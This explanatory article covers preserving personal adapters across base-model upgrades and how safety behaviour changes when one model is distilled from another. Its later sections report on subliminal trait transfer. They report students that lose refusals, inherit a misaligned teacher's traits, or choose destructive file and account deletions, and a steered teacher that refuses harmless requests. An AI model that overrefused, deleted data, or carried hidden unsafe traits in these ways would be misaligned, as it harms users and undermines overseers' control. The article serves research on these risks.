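If a developer trains Hanna's preference for short answers into an adapter, the assistant answers briefly without being told to. But it may stop doing so when the provider changes the underlying model.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model can learn a user's preference from ordinary conversation. Suppose Hanna responds to a long answer with "shorter, please". The training software shows the model her message and recalculates how likely the model would have been to write each word of that answer. Training then makes the words that lost probability less likely and the words that gained it more likely. In a test with a simulated user who liked concise, casual answers, a judging model chose the trained model's answers over the original's more than 85% of the time after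 50 exchanges. When the simulated user switched to the opposite taste after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted. The researchers didn't test what happens to such a preference when the base model changes.

### Why an adapter stops fitting

With a LoRA adapter, a layer turns its input x into Wx + BAx, where W is the base model's weight matrix and B and A are the adapter's matrices. A measures how strongly certain patterns appear in the input, and B turns those measurements into a correction to Wx.

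The correction depends on what reaches the layer. In an invented adapter, A is the row (1, 0) and B is the column (0, 2). If a sentence reaches the layer as (3, 1), A produces 3 and the correction is (0, 6). Suppose the provider then trains the base model further, and the same sentence now arrives as (1, 3). A produces 1, so the correction shrinks to (0, 2), a third of its earlier size, even though the adapter's file hasn't changed.

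After a bigger upgrade, the adapter may not load at all. From Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B, the number of layers falls from 28 to 24, and three quarters of the new layers use a different form of attention (the step that relates each word to the words before it) that lacks the matrices the old adapter attached to. The vocabulary grows from about 152,000 tokens to 248,000, and the tokens are renumbered. Phi-4-mini has as many layers as Phi-3.5-mini, but its vocabulary is six times larger and its attention matrices are arranged differently, so only some parts of the old adapter have a counterpart of the same shape in the new model.

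### Five ways to replace it

Chen and colleagues compared the options on film tagging. The model had to predict which of 15 tags a particular person would give a film, based on its description. The 19 users had each tagged between 92 and 251 films. The researchers trained on three quarters of each person's films and tested on the rest, rotating which quarter was held out. The vendor (the company that supplies the base model) provides a general tagging adapter trained on films tagged by other people, and the phone trains it further on films the user has tagged.

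Before the three upgrades, the old personal models got 54.3%, 58.9% and 57.0% of the tags right. The table shows the change after each upgrade, in percentage points. "2B" and "4B" are upgrades from Qwen3 to Qwen3.5 models with roughly 2 and 4 billion weights.

| Method | History the phone must keep | 2B | 4B | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start again from the vendor's new adapter | None | −15.4 | −12.1 | −13.7 |
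| Put eight similar tagged films in each prompt | Films and tags | −15.0 | −9.1 | −6.2 |
| Retrain on the user's history | Films and tags | +2.4 | +2.3 | +0.1 |
| Old model teaches, using the user's films | Films only | +1.9 | +0.6 | −0.3 |
| Old model teaches, using public films | None | −0.5 | −0.9 | −1.9 |
| Old model teaches, using invented films | None | −1.3 | −2.2 | −2.1 |

The simplest choice is to start again from the new base model, which belongs to a newer generation but contains no information about the user. This made tagging worse for 18 of the 19 users on the 2B upgrade, and nearly half of the answers the old model had got right became wrong.

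Putting examples in the prompt did surprisingly badly, given that written text transfers well in other settings. But the models were small, and Chen and colleagues mention earlier work in which larger models did better with retrieved examples than with personalized training, so this option is still worth testing on the model in question.

### Copying the old adapter

An adapter can be copied to a new base model only when that model has the same structure as the old one. Chen and colleagues tested copying with an update of Qwen3-4B that kept the layers and vocabulary but changed the weights and the way the model encodes word positions. The old adapter loaded without an error, but accuracy fell by 7.2 points to 51.6%. Of the 19 users, 18 were worse off, and 23% of the previously correct answers became wrong. The vendor's adapter scored 44.5%, so the copied adapter kept about half of the benefit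 of personalisation.

Khan, Li and colleagues (2024) report more encouraging results in *PortLLM*. They imitated a provider's update by training Mistral-7B further on general instruction data, then added adapters made for the original model. On yes-or-no reading questions, the updated model scored 90.2% with the old adapter and 90.7% with a newly trained one. On school mathematics, the old adapter did better, scoring 41.3% against 35.0% for the new one.

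They attribute this to how little the old adapter differs from a newly trained one. On average, the difference was 136 times smaller than the updated model with the old adapter added. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because an adapter is itself a small change to a very large model, and even leaving it out might look negligible by this measure. Comparing the difference with the size of the adapter would be more useful.

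In *ReLoRA*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1-8B further on biomedical papers, then shopping reviews, then computer science papers, then news, and tested copying the old adapter to the updated model. At every stage the old adapter did worse than it had on the original model but better than no adapter. That agrees with the film-tagging result. Khan and colleagues' simulated updates may have changed the model less than a real release does.

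ReLoRA therefore mixes the old adapter with a compressed version of the change in the base model, searches for the best proportions, and then trains the mixture on labelled data. In every setting, the search scaled up the old adapter by a factor of 1.4 to 1.9. Over six tasks, the whole process took 5,437 minutes and averaged 89.9% accuracy, compared with 12,628 minutes and 88.8% for training new adapters from scratch.

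This saves a company with thousands of adapters a lot of computing, but it needs the labelled data that a phone may have deleted. The old adapter also isn't always a good starting point. After the Qwen3-4B update, Chen and colleagues' results were 1.0 point worse for retraining and 5.1 points worse for teaching when they started from the copied adapter instead of the vendor's. They copied the adapter at its original strength and compared it with a good general adapter, whereas ReLoRA's comparison was with a blank one.

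### Translating the weights

When the old adapter's matrices don't match the new model's in shape, a program can try to convert them. The advantage is that this needs no examples from the user. *Cross-LoRA* (Xia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) uses singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into a ranked list of directions, each with a strength. The program finds the strongest directions in the old and new base models, aligns them, and uses that alignment to convert the adapter. This takes about 20 minutes on one graphics card.

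Xia and colleagues tested converted adapters on four small models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, using four sets of multiple-choice questions. They report an average relative gain over the plain model of 0.848% for converted adapters and 0.976% for adapters trained directly on the new model. But the 16 individual results they list for each kind average about 0.7% and 1.3%, respectively.

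Either way, these tests reveal little about transfer, because even a properly trained adapter hardly helped. The most informative test is the one where training helped most, which involved choosing how a short scene continues. Training raised Llama's score by 7.7% on this test, while the converted adapter raised it by 0.2%. A user's film tags resemble this case because the new model can't guess them without personal training.

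*LoRA-X* (Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues, 2025) describes an adapter designed to be moved between models. During training, the adapter can only strengthen or weaken directions that are already prominent in the base model. If the new model has similar directions, the same adjustments should work there. In one test with image generators, a transferred adapter had a quality score of 0.307, compared with 0.296 for one trained on the new model. An ordinary LoRA adapter moved in a similar way scored 0.247, compared with 0.315 for one trained on the new model.

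Nearly all of this evidence concerns image styles. The one text experiment moved an adapter between two versions of the very small TinyLlama model, and the researchers describe transfer between different families of models as an open problem. *GRAFT* (2026) also points out that the method works only for adapters trained under its restriction. An existing adapter would have to be retrained on its original data.

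Chen and colleagues tried a third published conversion, LoRASuite, on the Phi upgrade. The converted adapter got 8.9% of the tags right, while the new model got 26.3% with no adapter. They had to write the program themselves from the published equations, so they checked it by converting an adapter from Phi-3.5-mini to the same Phi-3.5-mini. A sound conversion should change nothing, but one user's accuracy fell by 25.8 points. When they replaced one operation in the formula, the same check left the adapter almost unchanged. The failure therefore seems to come from that formula and doesn't show that conversion can never work.

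### Retraining and its price in privacy

Retraining gave the best average accuracy on all three upgrades. It requires the film descriptions and the user's *labels*, which here are the tags the person chose. To retrain after every future upgrade, a phone has to keep those tags indefinitely, even if no app needs them any more.

Film tags are fairly harmless, but the same approach could cover which messages Hanna treats as urgent or how she edits a letter to her doctor. The messages may stay on the phone anyway, but a record of everything she did with them adds a risk. That is one reason to look for a method that works without such a record.

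### The old model as a teacher

During an upgrade, the old model still behaves as the user taught it, so its answers can replace the missing labels. Wang, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Trans-LoRA*, used this idea for companies whose clients don't let them keep training data. The new model wrote practice questions from five examples, a filter removed questions that didn't resemble the original data, and the old adapted model answered the rest. On 27 reasoning tasks, moving an adapter from Llama-2-7b to Gemma-7b raised the new model's score from 37.8% to 45.4%, compared with 43.3% for the old model with its adapter. On academic knowledge questions, the gain was less than a point.

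The filter has to be trained along with the first adapter, while the original data is still available, so a company must plan for the transfer in advance. But the filter may not be essential. When Chen and colleagues adapted it to choose invented film descriptions, accuracy changed by at most 0.6 points, although they didn't reproduce the full original method.

Their own system, Heirloom, applies the teaching idea to one person's phone. It works in five steps:

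1. The phone collects prompts. These are up to 128 of the user's own film descriptions or, if it has kept none, 512 descriptions that the vendor supplies or the new model invents.
2. It runs the old personal model once on each description and records a probability for each of the 15 tags.
3. It removes the old base model from memory and loads the new one with the vendor's new adapter.
4. It trains that adapter until the new model gives similar probabilities.
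5. It installs the result in place of the old adapter and deletes the recorded probabilities.

To get the probabilities, Heirloom takes the old model's raw score *z* for the first token of each tag and applies

*p*(tag) = exp(*z*(tag)) / (sum of exp(*z*) over all the tags)

Suppose there are only three tags, and the old model scores a film 2 for "dark comedy", 1 for "violence" and 0 for "romance". The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

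The new model calculates its own probabilities for the same tags. Training then reduces the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* (KL), which measures how far the new model's probabilities *q* are from the old model's *p*:

KL = sum over the tags of *p* × ln(*p* / *q*)

If the new model starts with 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the divergence is 0.60. After training moves it to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the divergence falls to 0.009. It would be zero if the two sets were identical. Heirloom averages the divergence over all the prompts.

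The two models divide text into different tokens, but this doesn't matter because both assign probabilities to the same 15 tags. The probabilities also give the new model more information than the top tag alone. In the example, they indicate that this person might well have chosen "violence" but probably not "romance". Using the full set of probabilities improved accuracy by 1.8 to 3.3 points over the top tag alone.

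### How much the teacher passes on

With the user's own films as prompts and no stored tags, Heirloom came within 0.5, 1.7 and 0.4 points of retraining on the three upgrades. These gaps are averages, and the method's effect on any one person is less certain because two identical retraining runs for the same user could differ by two to three points.

A control experiment shows that the personal adapter was responsible. Chen and colleagues repeated the procedure with the same films, but the teacher was the old base with the vendor's general adapter instead of the personal one. Accuracy ended 10.6 to 15.0 points below the old personal model's, about as bad as starting again.

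Teaching also preserved more of the old model's individual answers on two of the upgrades. Its negative flip rates were 14%, 15% and 13%, compared with 21%, 15% and 17% for retraining. Retraining corrected more of the old mistakes because it learned from the user's choices, while a model that learns from the old model copies its errors too. A user who is used to the assistant's habits may welcome this, but it can also pass a misunderstanding about the user from one generation to the next.

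The results depend on how much history the phone has kept. With inputs and labels, it can train the new model on them directly. With inputs alone, it can use the old model to label the films that model was trained on, and these labels largely match the user's own tags. With neither, it must use films the user may never have seen, and the old model's labels are less certain. Even then, film-tagging scores fell by at most 2.2 points. When the phone kept only 32 of the user's films, the results ranged from no change on the 2B upgrade to a 3.5-point drop on the 4B upgrade.

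If the old model can reproduce most of a person's tags from the film descriptions, deleting the tags doesn't delete the information. Someone who obtained the adapter, the base model and the list of films could recover much of it. Chen and colleagues also warn of membership-inference attacks, which try to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. Heirloom keeps everything on the phone, but a user who wants to erase what the assistant learned has to delete the history, the adapter and any new adapter made from the old one.

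### Longer histories and free text

Film tagging suits the method well, because 128 descriptions covered the whole training history of 16 of the 19 users. Chen and colleagues also had the model predict the star ratings that 100 people gave in product reviews, with 450 training reviews per person. On the 4B upgrade, the old model scored 73.8%. Teaching with 128 reviews reached 72.9%, and 67 of the 100 users were worse off than before. Teaching with all 450 reviews reached 74.5%, slightly below the 75.1% from retraining.

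Invented prompts did much worse here than on films. For the first 20 users, teaching with reviews written by the new model left accuracy 4.8 points below the old model's, while teaching with reviews by other people left it only 0.9 points below. A vendor that wants to support users without saved history would benefit from supplying realistic prompts.

The third task was to write the headline a particular user would give an article. This task has no fixed list of answers, so the new model learns to reproduce headlines written by the old one. The score, ROUGE-L, measures how much of a generated headline's wording appears in the same order in the user's own headline, from 0 to 100.

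| Headlines, ten users | 2B upgrade | 4B upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Old personal model | 12.66 | 13.41 |
| Vendor's new adapter | 11.07 | 12.11 |
| Old model teaches, up to 512 articles | 12.31 | 13.63 |
| Retraining on the full history | 13.11 | 14.62 |

Teaching kept most or all of what the old model had learned, but retraining was better for nine of the ten users on each upgrade. A single headline gives less information about a person's taste than a full set of probabilities. The scores are low throughout, so even the best model rarely wrote what the user would have written. Hanna's preference for short answers is closer to this task than to film tagging because it concerns how the assistant writes, but writing short answers is a much simpler habit to copy than a personal headline style.

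### Time, battery and memory

On a OnePlus 15 phone, teaching the new 4B model from a typical user's 83 stored films took 38 minutes and used 20% of the battery, compared with 5.3% for retraining with labels. Each pass over the data took about as long with either method, but teaching needed eight passes and retraining needed two.

Without stored films, the phone has to process many more prompts. Four passes over the public descriptions took about two hours and an estimated 60% of the battery, and invented descriptions took slightly more. Searching for the best number of passes over the public descriptions would have taken almost 15 hours. For stored films, that search made almost no difference to accuracy, so the phone can skip it and easily finish during an overnight charge.

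The phone runs the models one after the other because it can't hold both in memory. Training the new model left 2.2 GB free, and the old base needed 3.9 GB. The teacher's recorded probabilities for 128 films take up less than 4 kilobytes, so the phone can easily keep them after unloading the teacher. But the old base has to stay in storage until the teacher has answered every prompt. If the vendor's update deletes it first, the personal adapter can't run and the phone can't use this method.

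### Preferences are not prohibitions

Tags, ratings and headlines are matters of taste. Nobody has shown that an adapter can carry a rule such as Hanna's about mail. The other adapter studies are even further from showing this, because they mostly use general tests such as classifying news, answering exam questions or generating images in a certain style.

An average result that is good enough for a preference could be unacceptable for a rule. In Heirloom's best film-tagging results, at least 13% of the answers that had been right became wrong. If the new model stopped asking for approval in 13% of the cases where the old one had asked, Hanna would lose mail. Film-tagging results can't be used to predict how often that would happen, though.

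The choice of prompts could also cause a preference to be lost, because the new model learns only from the old model's responses to those prompts. If Hanna's stored requests are mostly for summaries and translations, few of them would show that the old model asks before deleting anything, and those few would count for little in an average over all the prompts. The vendor could add requests that test this rule, but only if it knew she had it. Training on another model's answers can also weaken general safety behaviour or pass on unintended traits, and Chen and colleagues did not test for either effect.

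An adapter would be a reasonable place to store Hanna's preference for short answers, but her mail rule is safer outside the weights. If the phone keeps the old model for the transfer anyway, it could give both models the same requests to tidy a test mailbox, and delete the old model only if the new one still asks before acting.

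## Safety behaviour when one model is trained on another's answers

Distillation can move a personal adapter to a new base model, but developers more often use it to make a small, cheap model from a large one. If the small model then takes over as a user's assistant, the user also depends on cautions they never wrote down, such as refusing dangerous requests. The small model (the student) usually has some of these already, because developers tend to start from a model with safety training, and the large model (the teacher) has its own. After distillation, the student might keep its own cautions, take on the teacher's, or end up with fewer than either model had. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) points out that evaluations usually check whether the student kept the teacher's skills, but not whether it kept the teacher's safety behaviour.

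### What the training examples leave out

In distillation, a student model learns only from a teacher model's answers to the prompts supplied. If none of those prompts calls for a refusal, the training does nothing to preserve the student's ability to refuse. But it changes weights that the student also uses for all other requests, so the student's refusals can change even though the training didn't target them.

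Suppose Hanna's provider trains a student model on her old assistant's answers to 10,000 requests for summaries, translations and travel plans. The old assistant had her mail rule in its instructions but would have written the same answers without it, so the student can't learn the rule from them. The student may also get worse at following such rules, because none of the examples shows an assistant asking first.

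A developer can measure how much an example reveals about a rule by running the teacher on it with and without the rule and comparing the probabilities of what it does next. For a translation, the probabilities are the same, so the KL divergence between them is zero. For a request to tidy the inbox, suppose the teacher asks first with probability 0.9 and deletes with probability 0.1 when it has the rule, but asks with probability 0.2 and deletes with probability 0.8 when it doesn't. The divergence is then 1.15 in one direction and 1.36 in the other, or 1.25 on average. A student can learn the rule only from examples where the divergence is above zero.

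### Harmless training that weakens refusals

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, distilled three models into smaller ones from the same families, using about 15,000 everyday instructions. Half of the training signal came from reference answers and half from the larger model's probabilities.

They prepared the data in two formats. The chat format includes the markers that separate a user's turn from the assistant's, while the plain format has the same content without them. They tested every student in chat format, the format a product would use. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each student answered instead of refusing on two standard tests.

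| Student and test | Before | After chat-format training | After plain-format training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, HarmBench | 12.2 | 39.8 | 29.8 |
| Gemma 2B, HarmBench | 11.6 | 19.6 | 14.3 |
| Qwen 3B, HarmBench | 17.7 | 30.8 | 17.8 |
| Llama 3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 30.9 | 27.4 |
| Gemma 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 51.4 | 19.2 |
| Qwen 3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 41.0 | 34.9 |

The plain format did less damage, but the students also learned less from it. Llama's score on ordinary instructions rose from 19.8 to 29.0 with the chat format and to 24.8 with the plain one. Mixing the formats equally gave Gemma nearly all the improvement in usefulness, but its SORRY-Bench figure still rose to 38.9%.

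The teacher doesn't seem to be the main cause. When the researchers trained Gemma in chat format on the reference answers alone, with no teacher, it answered 53.2% of the SORRY-Bench requests, slightly more than after distillation. Qwen's HarmBench figure was about the same with or without a teacher. Llama was the exception, at 22.5% without a teacher and 39.8% with one.

Budathoki and colleagues also gave the teacher and student different formats. They conclude that the student's format is the main driver, but their results suggest that the combination of formats matters more. When only one of the two used the chat markers, Llama answered 11.4% or 13.4% of the HarmBench requests, close to its original rate, and Gemma stayed below 19% on SORRY-Bench. The large safety losses appeared when both used the markers.

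One possible explanation is that a model's refusals are tied to the chat markers, and training on thousands of helpful answers that follow those markers weakens the link. To look for this, the researchers calculated a *refusal direction*, the average difference between a model's internal activity on harmful and on harmless requests. On a scale where 1 means unchanged, this direction scored 0.53 for Gemma, 0.54 for Qwen and 0.75 for Llama after chat-format training, and 0.97 or higher after plain-format training. However, Llama's HarmBench figure more than doubled after plain-format training, so a model can refuse less often even when the direction barely changes.

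Budathoki and colleagues suggest training in plain format and deploying in chat format. This works only if every request arrives in chat format. When they gave SORRY-Bench requests in plain format to the students trained in that format, Gemma answered 41.0%, up from 19.9% before training, and Qwen answered 57.7%, up from 44.9%.

### Using refusals as training data

An obvious remedy is to include harmful requests, so that the student is also trained on the teacher's refusals. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, with o1-mini, an older OpenAI reasoning model, as the teacher. They trained three students on its replies to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages, then tested the students on 3,150 other harmful prompts, also in ten languages, with GPT-4o as the judge. The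 teacher gave unsafe replies to 3.1% of the test prompts. The table gives the students' percentages.

| Student | Before | Trained on all replies | Trained on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |

Training on all the replies made Gemma and Qwen less safe. Llama's change was too small to distinguish from chance.

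The likely cause is what Zhang and colleagues call *boundary* data, the third of o1-mini's replies that discussed a sensitive subject carefully without giving dangerous help. The teacher had reasoned about how far to go, but the students were trained only on the finished replies. They could learn that a long, helpful reply to such a question is acceptable without learning where to stop. When the researchers removed these replies, Llama and Qwen became safer than they had been before training. Part of that improvement may come from training on less data.

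Training could weaken a user's rule in the same way. Suppose the old assistant asked Hanna before deleting some newsletters, but the training example begins after she approved. The student would be trained on an example of an assistant deleting mail, with no sign that it had asked.

All three students also got worse at school mathematics, by 4.6 to 7.8 points, and removing the boundary replies hardly helped. The training data contained no Swahili. Before training, 87% of Qwen's replies to Swahili prompts were incoherent or irrelevant. After training, that share fell by about ten points, and the share of unsafe replies rose by a similar amount. The model had seemed safer in Swahili partly because it couldn't answer. An assistant that can't operate a mailbox will likewise pass any test of whether it deletes mail without approval.

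### Better answers with worse explanations

A student can also learn a task without learning the limits the teacher observes when doing it. In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) taught Llama 3 8B to judge when a question about groups of people calls for treating them differently. For example, a Catholic diocese may prefer a Catholic to run its religious education, but a company shouldn't consider ethnicity when it hires a programmer. The teacher, DeepSeek-Chat, received the correct verdicts for 4,800 training questions and wrote short explanations, with instructions not to repeat harmful content.

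Distillation raised the student's accuracy from 39.0% to 68.2%, but on 435 of the 1,624 test questions (26.8%), the distilled model's explanation was more harmful than the original model's. In the paper's example, the original model wrongly objected to the diocese's preference but gave a harmless reason. The distilled model reached the right verdict, but its explanation included the claim that Catholics have a superior understanding of morality.

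The teacher's explanations had problems of this kind on only 2.0% of prompts, so the student can't have copied most of its problems from them. The teacher was instructed to avoid harmful content, but the student received only the finished explanations, which don't state that instruction. Some of the increase may also come from the student answering more often, since the original model had refused or hedged on about a quarter of the questions.

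To repair the damage, Pan and colleagues had the teacher write safer explanations for the 435 cases and trained the student further on these and the original data. The number of cases fell to 119 with no loss of accuracy, but the researchers measured this drop on the same test questions they had used for the repair. A separate test with 280 open-ended questions is better evidence. In that test, the repaired model handled harmful premises properly 90.0% of the time, compared with 69.3% for the original.

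Preventing the problem from the start was harder. Stricter safety instructions for the teacher reduced the number of cases from 435 to 182, but accuracy on questions that call for equal treatment fell from 71.6% to 59.6%.

### A safer teacher does not always make a safer student

In *deliberative alignment*, the teacher receives a written safety policy with each prompt and writes out its reasoning and its answer. The developer then removes the policy and trains the student on the prompts, reasoning and answers. The student is supposed to learn to apply the policy without having it in its context window, so this is one of the closest existing methods to moving a written rule into a model's weights.

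Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) tested this kind of training with seven teacher models and six students in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*. Larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers on the training prompts, but their students weren't consistently safer. Some capable teachers worked badly with particular students, even when both came from the same base model. Small teachers also hurt general performance. A student with 14 billion weights lost about half its score on general tests after training on reasoning from a teacher with 1.5 billion.

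The students' failures were also inconsistent. When Pathmanathan and Huang drew eight answers to each harmful request, many of the requests that a student had failed on a single try got safe answers more than half the time. When a student answered unsafely, its internal state tended to be closer to that of the same model before distillation. Students therefore seem to revert to their earlier behaviour when they fail.

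The researchers used this to choose the answer, out of eight, whose internal state differed most from the old model's. On average, this cut successful attacks by 28% to 35% on three tests, but it also lowered scores by 7.6% in mathematics and 11.4% in general knowledge. The provider has to generate eight answers to every request and keep the old model.

Training on another model's answers may also reduce caution more easily than it increases it. In *Imprinting* (2026), Granite students of a teacher that accepted harm were less inclined to avoid harm than students of an unmodified teacher in all six comparisons, five of them statistically significant. Students of a teacher that avoided harm showed no consistent improvement.

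### Passing on refusals without the excess

In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) show that distillation can strengthen refusals with little damage elsewhere. They made the teacher by copying the student and adding the student's refusal direction to the copy's internal activity at every word. The copy refused almost everything, including at least 96% of 805 harmless requests. Asked for an easy way to clean a showerhead, one copy warned that this could harm the user's health and the environment.

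A student that imitated this teacher fully would be useless, so SafeSteer limits what it can learn. The student writes its own replies to 100 harmful requests. At each step, training compares the two models' probabilities for only 50 tokens, the ones that the added direction promotes most consistently, such as those for "sorry", "illegal" and "unethical":

loss = sum over the 50 tokens of *p*(student) × ln(*p*(student) / *p*(teacher))

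The rest of the vocabulary doesn't enter the loss, and neither do the teacher's replies to harmless requests.

Across seven tests, the average share of harmful requests answered fell from 4.6% to 1.5% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 2.9% to 0.9% for Qwen3 4B. The two Llama models improved less, from 5.3% to 4.1% and from 3.8% to 3.5%. After training, the models refused between 1.2% and 4.0% of the harmless requests, compared with 1.4% to 2.2% before. These were everyday requests, so the figures don't show how the models treat harmless questions on sensitive subjects. Average scores for general ability changed by less than a point when the models always chose the most probable word. With more random word choice, the smaller Llama's average fell from 60.1 to 55.6.

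The results depended heavily on which tokens the researchers chose. Training on the whole vocabulary lowered the smaller Llama's average for mathematics and programming from 44.9 to about 41. When the researchers picked the 50 tokens using replies from the unmodified model, most were line breaks. After training on those tokens, Llama 3 8B answered 75% of the harmful requests on one test, up from 1%.

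Unlike the less successful experiments, SafeSteer uses prompts that call for refusals, has an unambiguous signal from the teacher, and trains the student on its own replies instead of another model's. It also needs a student that can already refuse. Hanna's mail rule isn't in the student's weights before training, so the method has nothing to strengthen.

### Training a model to obey the rules in its instructions

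A rule such as Hanna's can stay in the model's input, while training makes the model more likely to follow any rules given there. *DUET* (Li, Li and Que, 2026) tested this with business rules, such as not revealing personal data or the names of internal tools. About three quarters of its 2,500 training examples were requests that could lead the model to break a rule, and the rest were permitted requests in the same setting.

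DUET runs the teacher with and without the rule, as in the inbox example above, and finds the 10% of token positions in a reply where the two differ most. At those positions and the neighbouring tokens, it trains the student towards the teacher with the rule and away from the one without it. On permitted requests, the student imitates the teacher with the rule. The table gives percentages for two small students.

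| Model | Obeyed the rule | Helped with permitted requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B before training | 41.5 | 79.0 |
| After ordinary distillation | 51.0–54.8 | 87.0–91.0 |
| After DUET | 72.3 | 93.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B before training | 46.8 | 86.0 |
| After ordinary distillation | 81.0–81.3 | 84.0–88.0 |
| After DUET | 83.8 | 88.0 |

For the Qwen3 student, ordinary distillation did almost as well as DUET. The training prompts, which made the rules matter, probably contributed more than DUET itself. With Qwen2.5, whose teacher obeyed rules less reliably, DUET added 17.5 points.

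The students also avoided the teacher's excessive caution. During training, the teacher had an extra reminder to obey the rule. With it, the Qwen3 teacher helped with only 46% of permitted requests, while its students helped with at least 84%. The part of DUET that covers permitted requests seems essential for this. Without it, the Qwen2.5 student obeyed rules about as often but helped with only 62% of permitted requests.

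A third of the 600 test cases designed to induce a violation used rules that were absent from the training data, but the main results don't report these cases separately. On SysBench, a public test of many kinds of standing instruction, the Qwen2.5 student satisfied 30.4% of the requirements before DUET and 34.4% after. Training on prohibitions therefore only slightly improved compliance with instructions in general.

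### From general refusals to one user's rule

Results such as the rise from 12.2% to 39.8% on HarmBench show that a student can improve at its tasks while losing a behaviour that the training data never called for. They can't be used to estimate the risk to Hanna's inbox, because how a model responds to dangerous requests doesn't show whether it will obey her rule.

DUET's results are closer to her case, because the rules arrive as text and vary from one request to the next, but those rules limit what a model may reveal, while hers limits what it may do. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested actions in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*. They distilled students from a teacher that habitually deleted files and accounts, using training examples that contained no deletions. On tasks that left the choice open, one set of students chose a destructive action first 35.5%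 of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original model. On 20 tasks where the prompt forbade destruction, nearly every group of students destroyed something in at most 3% of trials, although one group did so in 14.1%.

This suggests that a written prohibition survives distillation better than unwritten caution does. If Hanna had never stated her rule because the old assistant always asked anyway, a distilled successor would be riskier for her. Even 3% would be too many for mail she can't recover. The prohibitions in these tasks were also short and recent, not buried in months of conversation.

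No published study appears to have distilled an assistant that one person had used for a long time and then tested whether the new model followed that person's rules. Until one does, a provider would be wise to keep users' rules as text and to include in the training data both requests where such rules matter and similar requests where they don't. The provider can invent the rules for these requests, so it wouldn't need Hanna's mail.

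## Traits that pass to a student model without appearing in the data

Dang and colleagues trained student models on examples that contained no deletions, yet the students picked up a habit of deleting things. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (*Nature*, April 2026), Cloud, Le and colleagues described this effect, which they named *subliminal learning*. A student acquires a teacher's trait from training data that shows no sign of it. In their best-known example, a liking for owls passed from one model to another through lists of numbers. A user's tastes might reach a new model in the same way, through answers that seem unrelated to them.

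### The owl experiment

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the work with the original code. The procedure has five steps:

1. The researchers instruct a model to love owls and think about them all the time. This model is the teacher.
2. They show it the start of a number sequence and ask for up to ten more numbers, 30,000 times.
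3. A filter discards every reply that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers. The researchers draw 10,000 replies from the rest.
4. They train a fresh copy of the same base model on these replies, without the instruction about owls. This copy is the student.
5. They ask the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" and count how often it names the owl.

A second student, the control, gets the same training, but on numbers from a model that had no instruction about owls. If only the first student changes its favourite animal, training on number sequences alone can't be the cause.

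The original study mainly used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, which outsiders can no longer fine-tune, so later researchers have worked with models whose weights are public. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of Qwen2.5-7B's answers naming the owl rose from 1.1% to 30.7%. Results varied greatly between training runs, with a standard deviation of 15.7 points.

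Harmful traits can pass in the same way. When Cloud and colleagues used a *misaligned* teacher, one that behaves in ways its developers wouldn't want, its students became misaligned too. When Liu and colleagues ran this test with number sequences, 29.5% of the Qwen students' answers were misaligned, compared with none before training. The figure for Llama students was 0.6%.

*Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* measures how much of a teacher's unsafe behavior passes to its student. The least safe Qwen teacher gave unsafe answers to 92% of harmful requests, compared with 4% for the normal version. A student trained only on that teacher's answers to harmless prompts gave unsafe answers to 60%, compared with 6% for a student of the normal teacher. The student therefore acquired (60 − 6) / (92 − 4), or 61%, of the teacher's increase in unsafe answers.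 Comparing the two students excludes the loss of refusals that distillation can cause with any teacher. With Llama 2, the clearest results showed transfer of 25% and 32%, and one teacher that gave unsafe answers to 45% of requests had a student that did so for only 5%.

### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a teacher and student that start from the same weights. If training changes the teacher slightly, and the student then takes one sufficiently small training step towards the teacher's outputs, that step can't make the student worse by the measure the teacher was trained on. This holds for any prompts, including ones unrelated to the teacher's training. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) say more simply, in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, that the step moves the student's weights towards the teacher's.

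An invented model with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows how a trait can pass to a student through unrelated data. The model's output on number prompts is *a* + *b*, and its liking for owls is *a*. Teacher and student both start with both weights at 0. Training on owls raises the teacher's *a* to 1, so its number output also rises to 1. The student is then trained to match that output. Because *a* and *b* contribute equally to it, training raises both to 0.5. The student's number output is now 1 and its liking for owls is 0.5, although none of its training concerned owls.

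In a real model, let *d* be the small change in the teacher's weights, and let the matrix *J* describe how each weight affects the outputs on the training prompts. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *Jd*. If the student takes a step of size *η* to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by *η* *J*ᵀ*Jd*. The product of this change with *d* is

*η* × |*Jd*|²

which can't be negative. The student therefore never moves in a direction opposed to the teacher's change, and the product is zero only if that change left no trace in the outputs.

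The argument doesn't hold when the student starts from different weights. A second model might also have a number output of *a* + *b*, but a liking for owls of *a* − *b*. Matching the same numbers would also raise both of its weights to 0.5, so its liking for owls would stay at 0.

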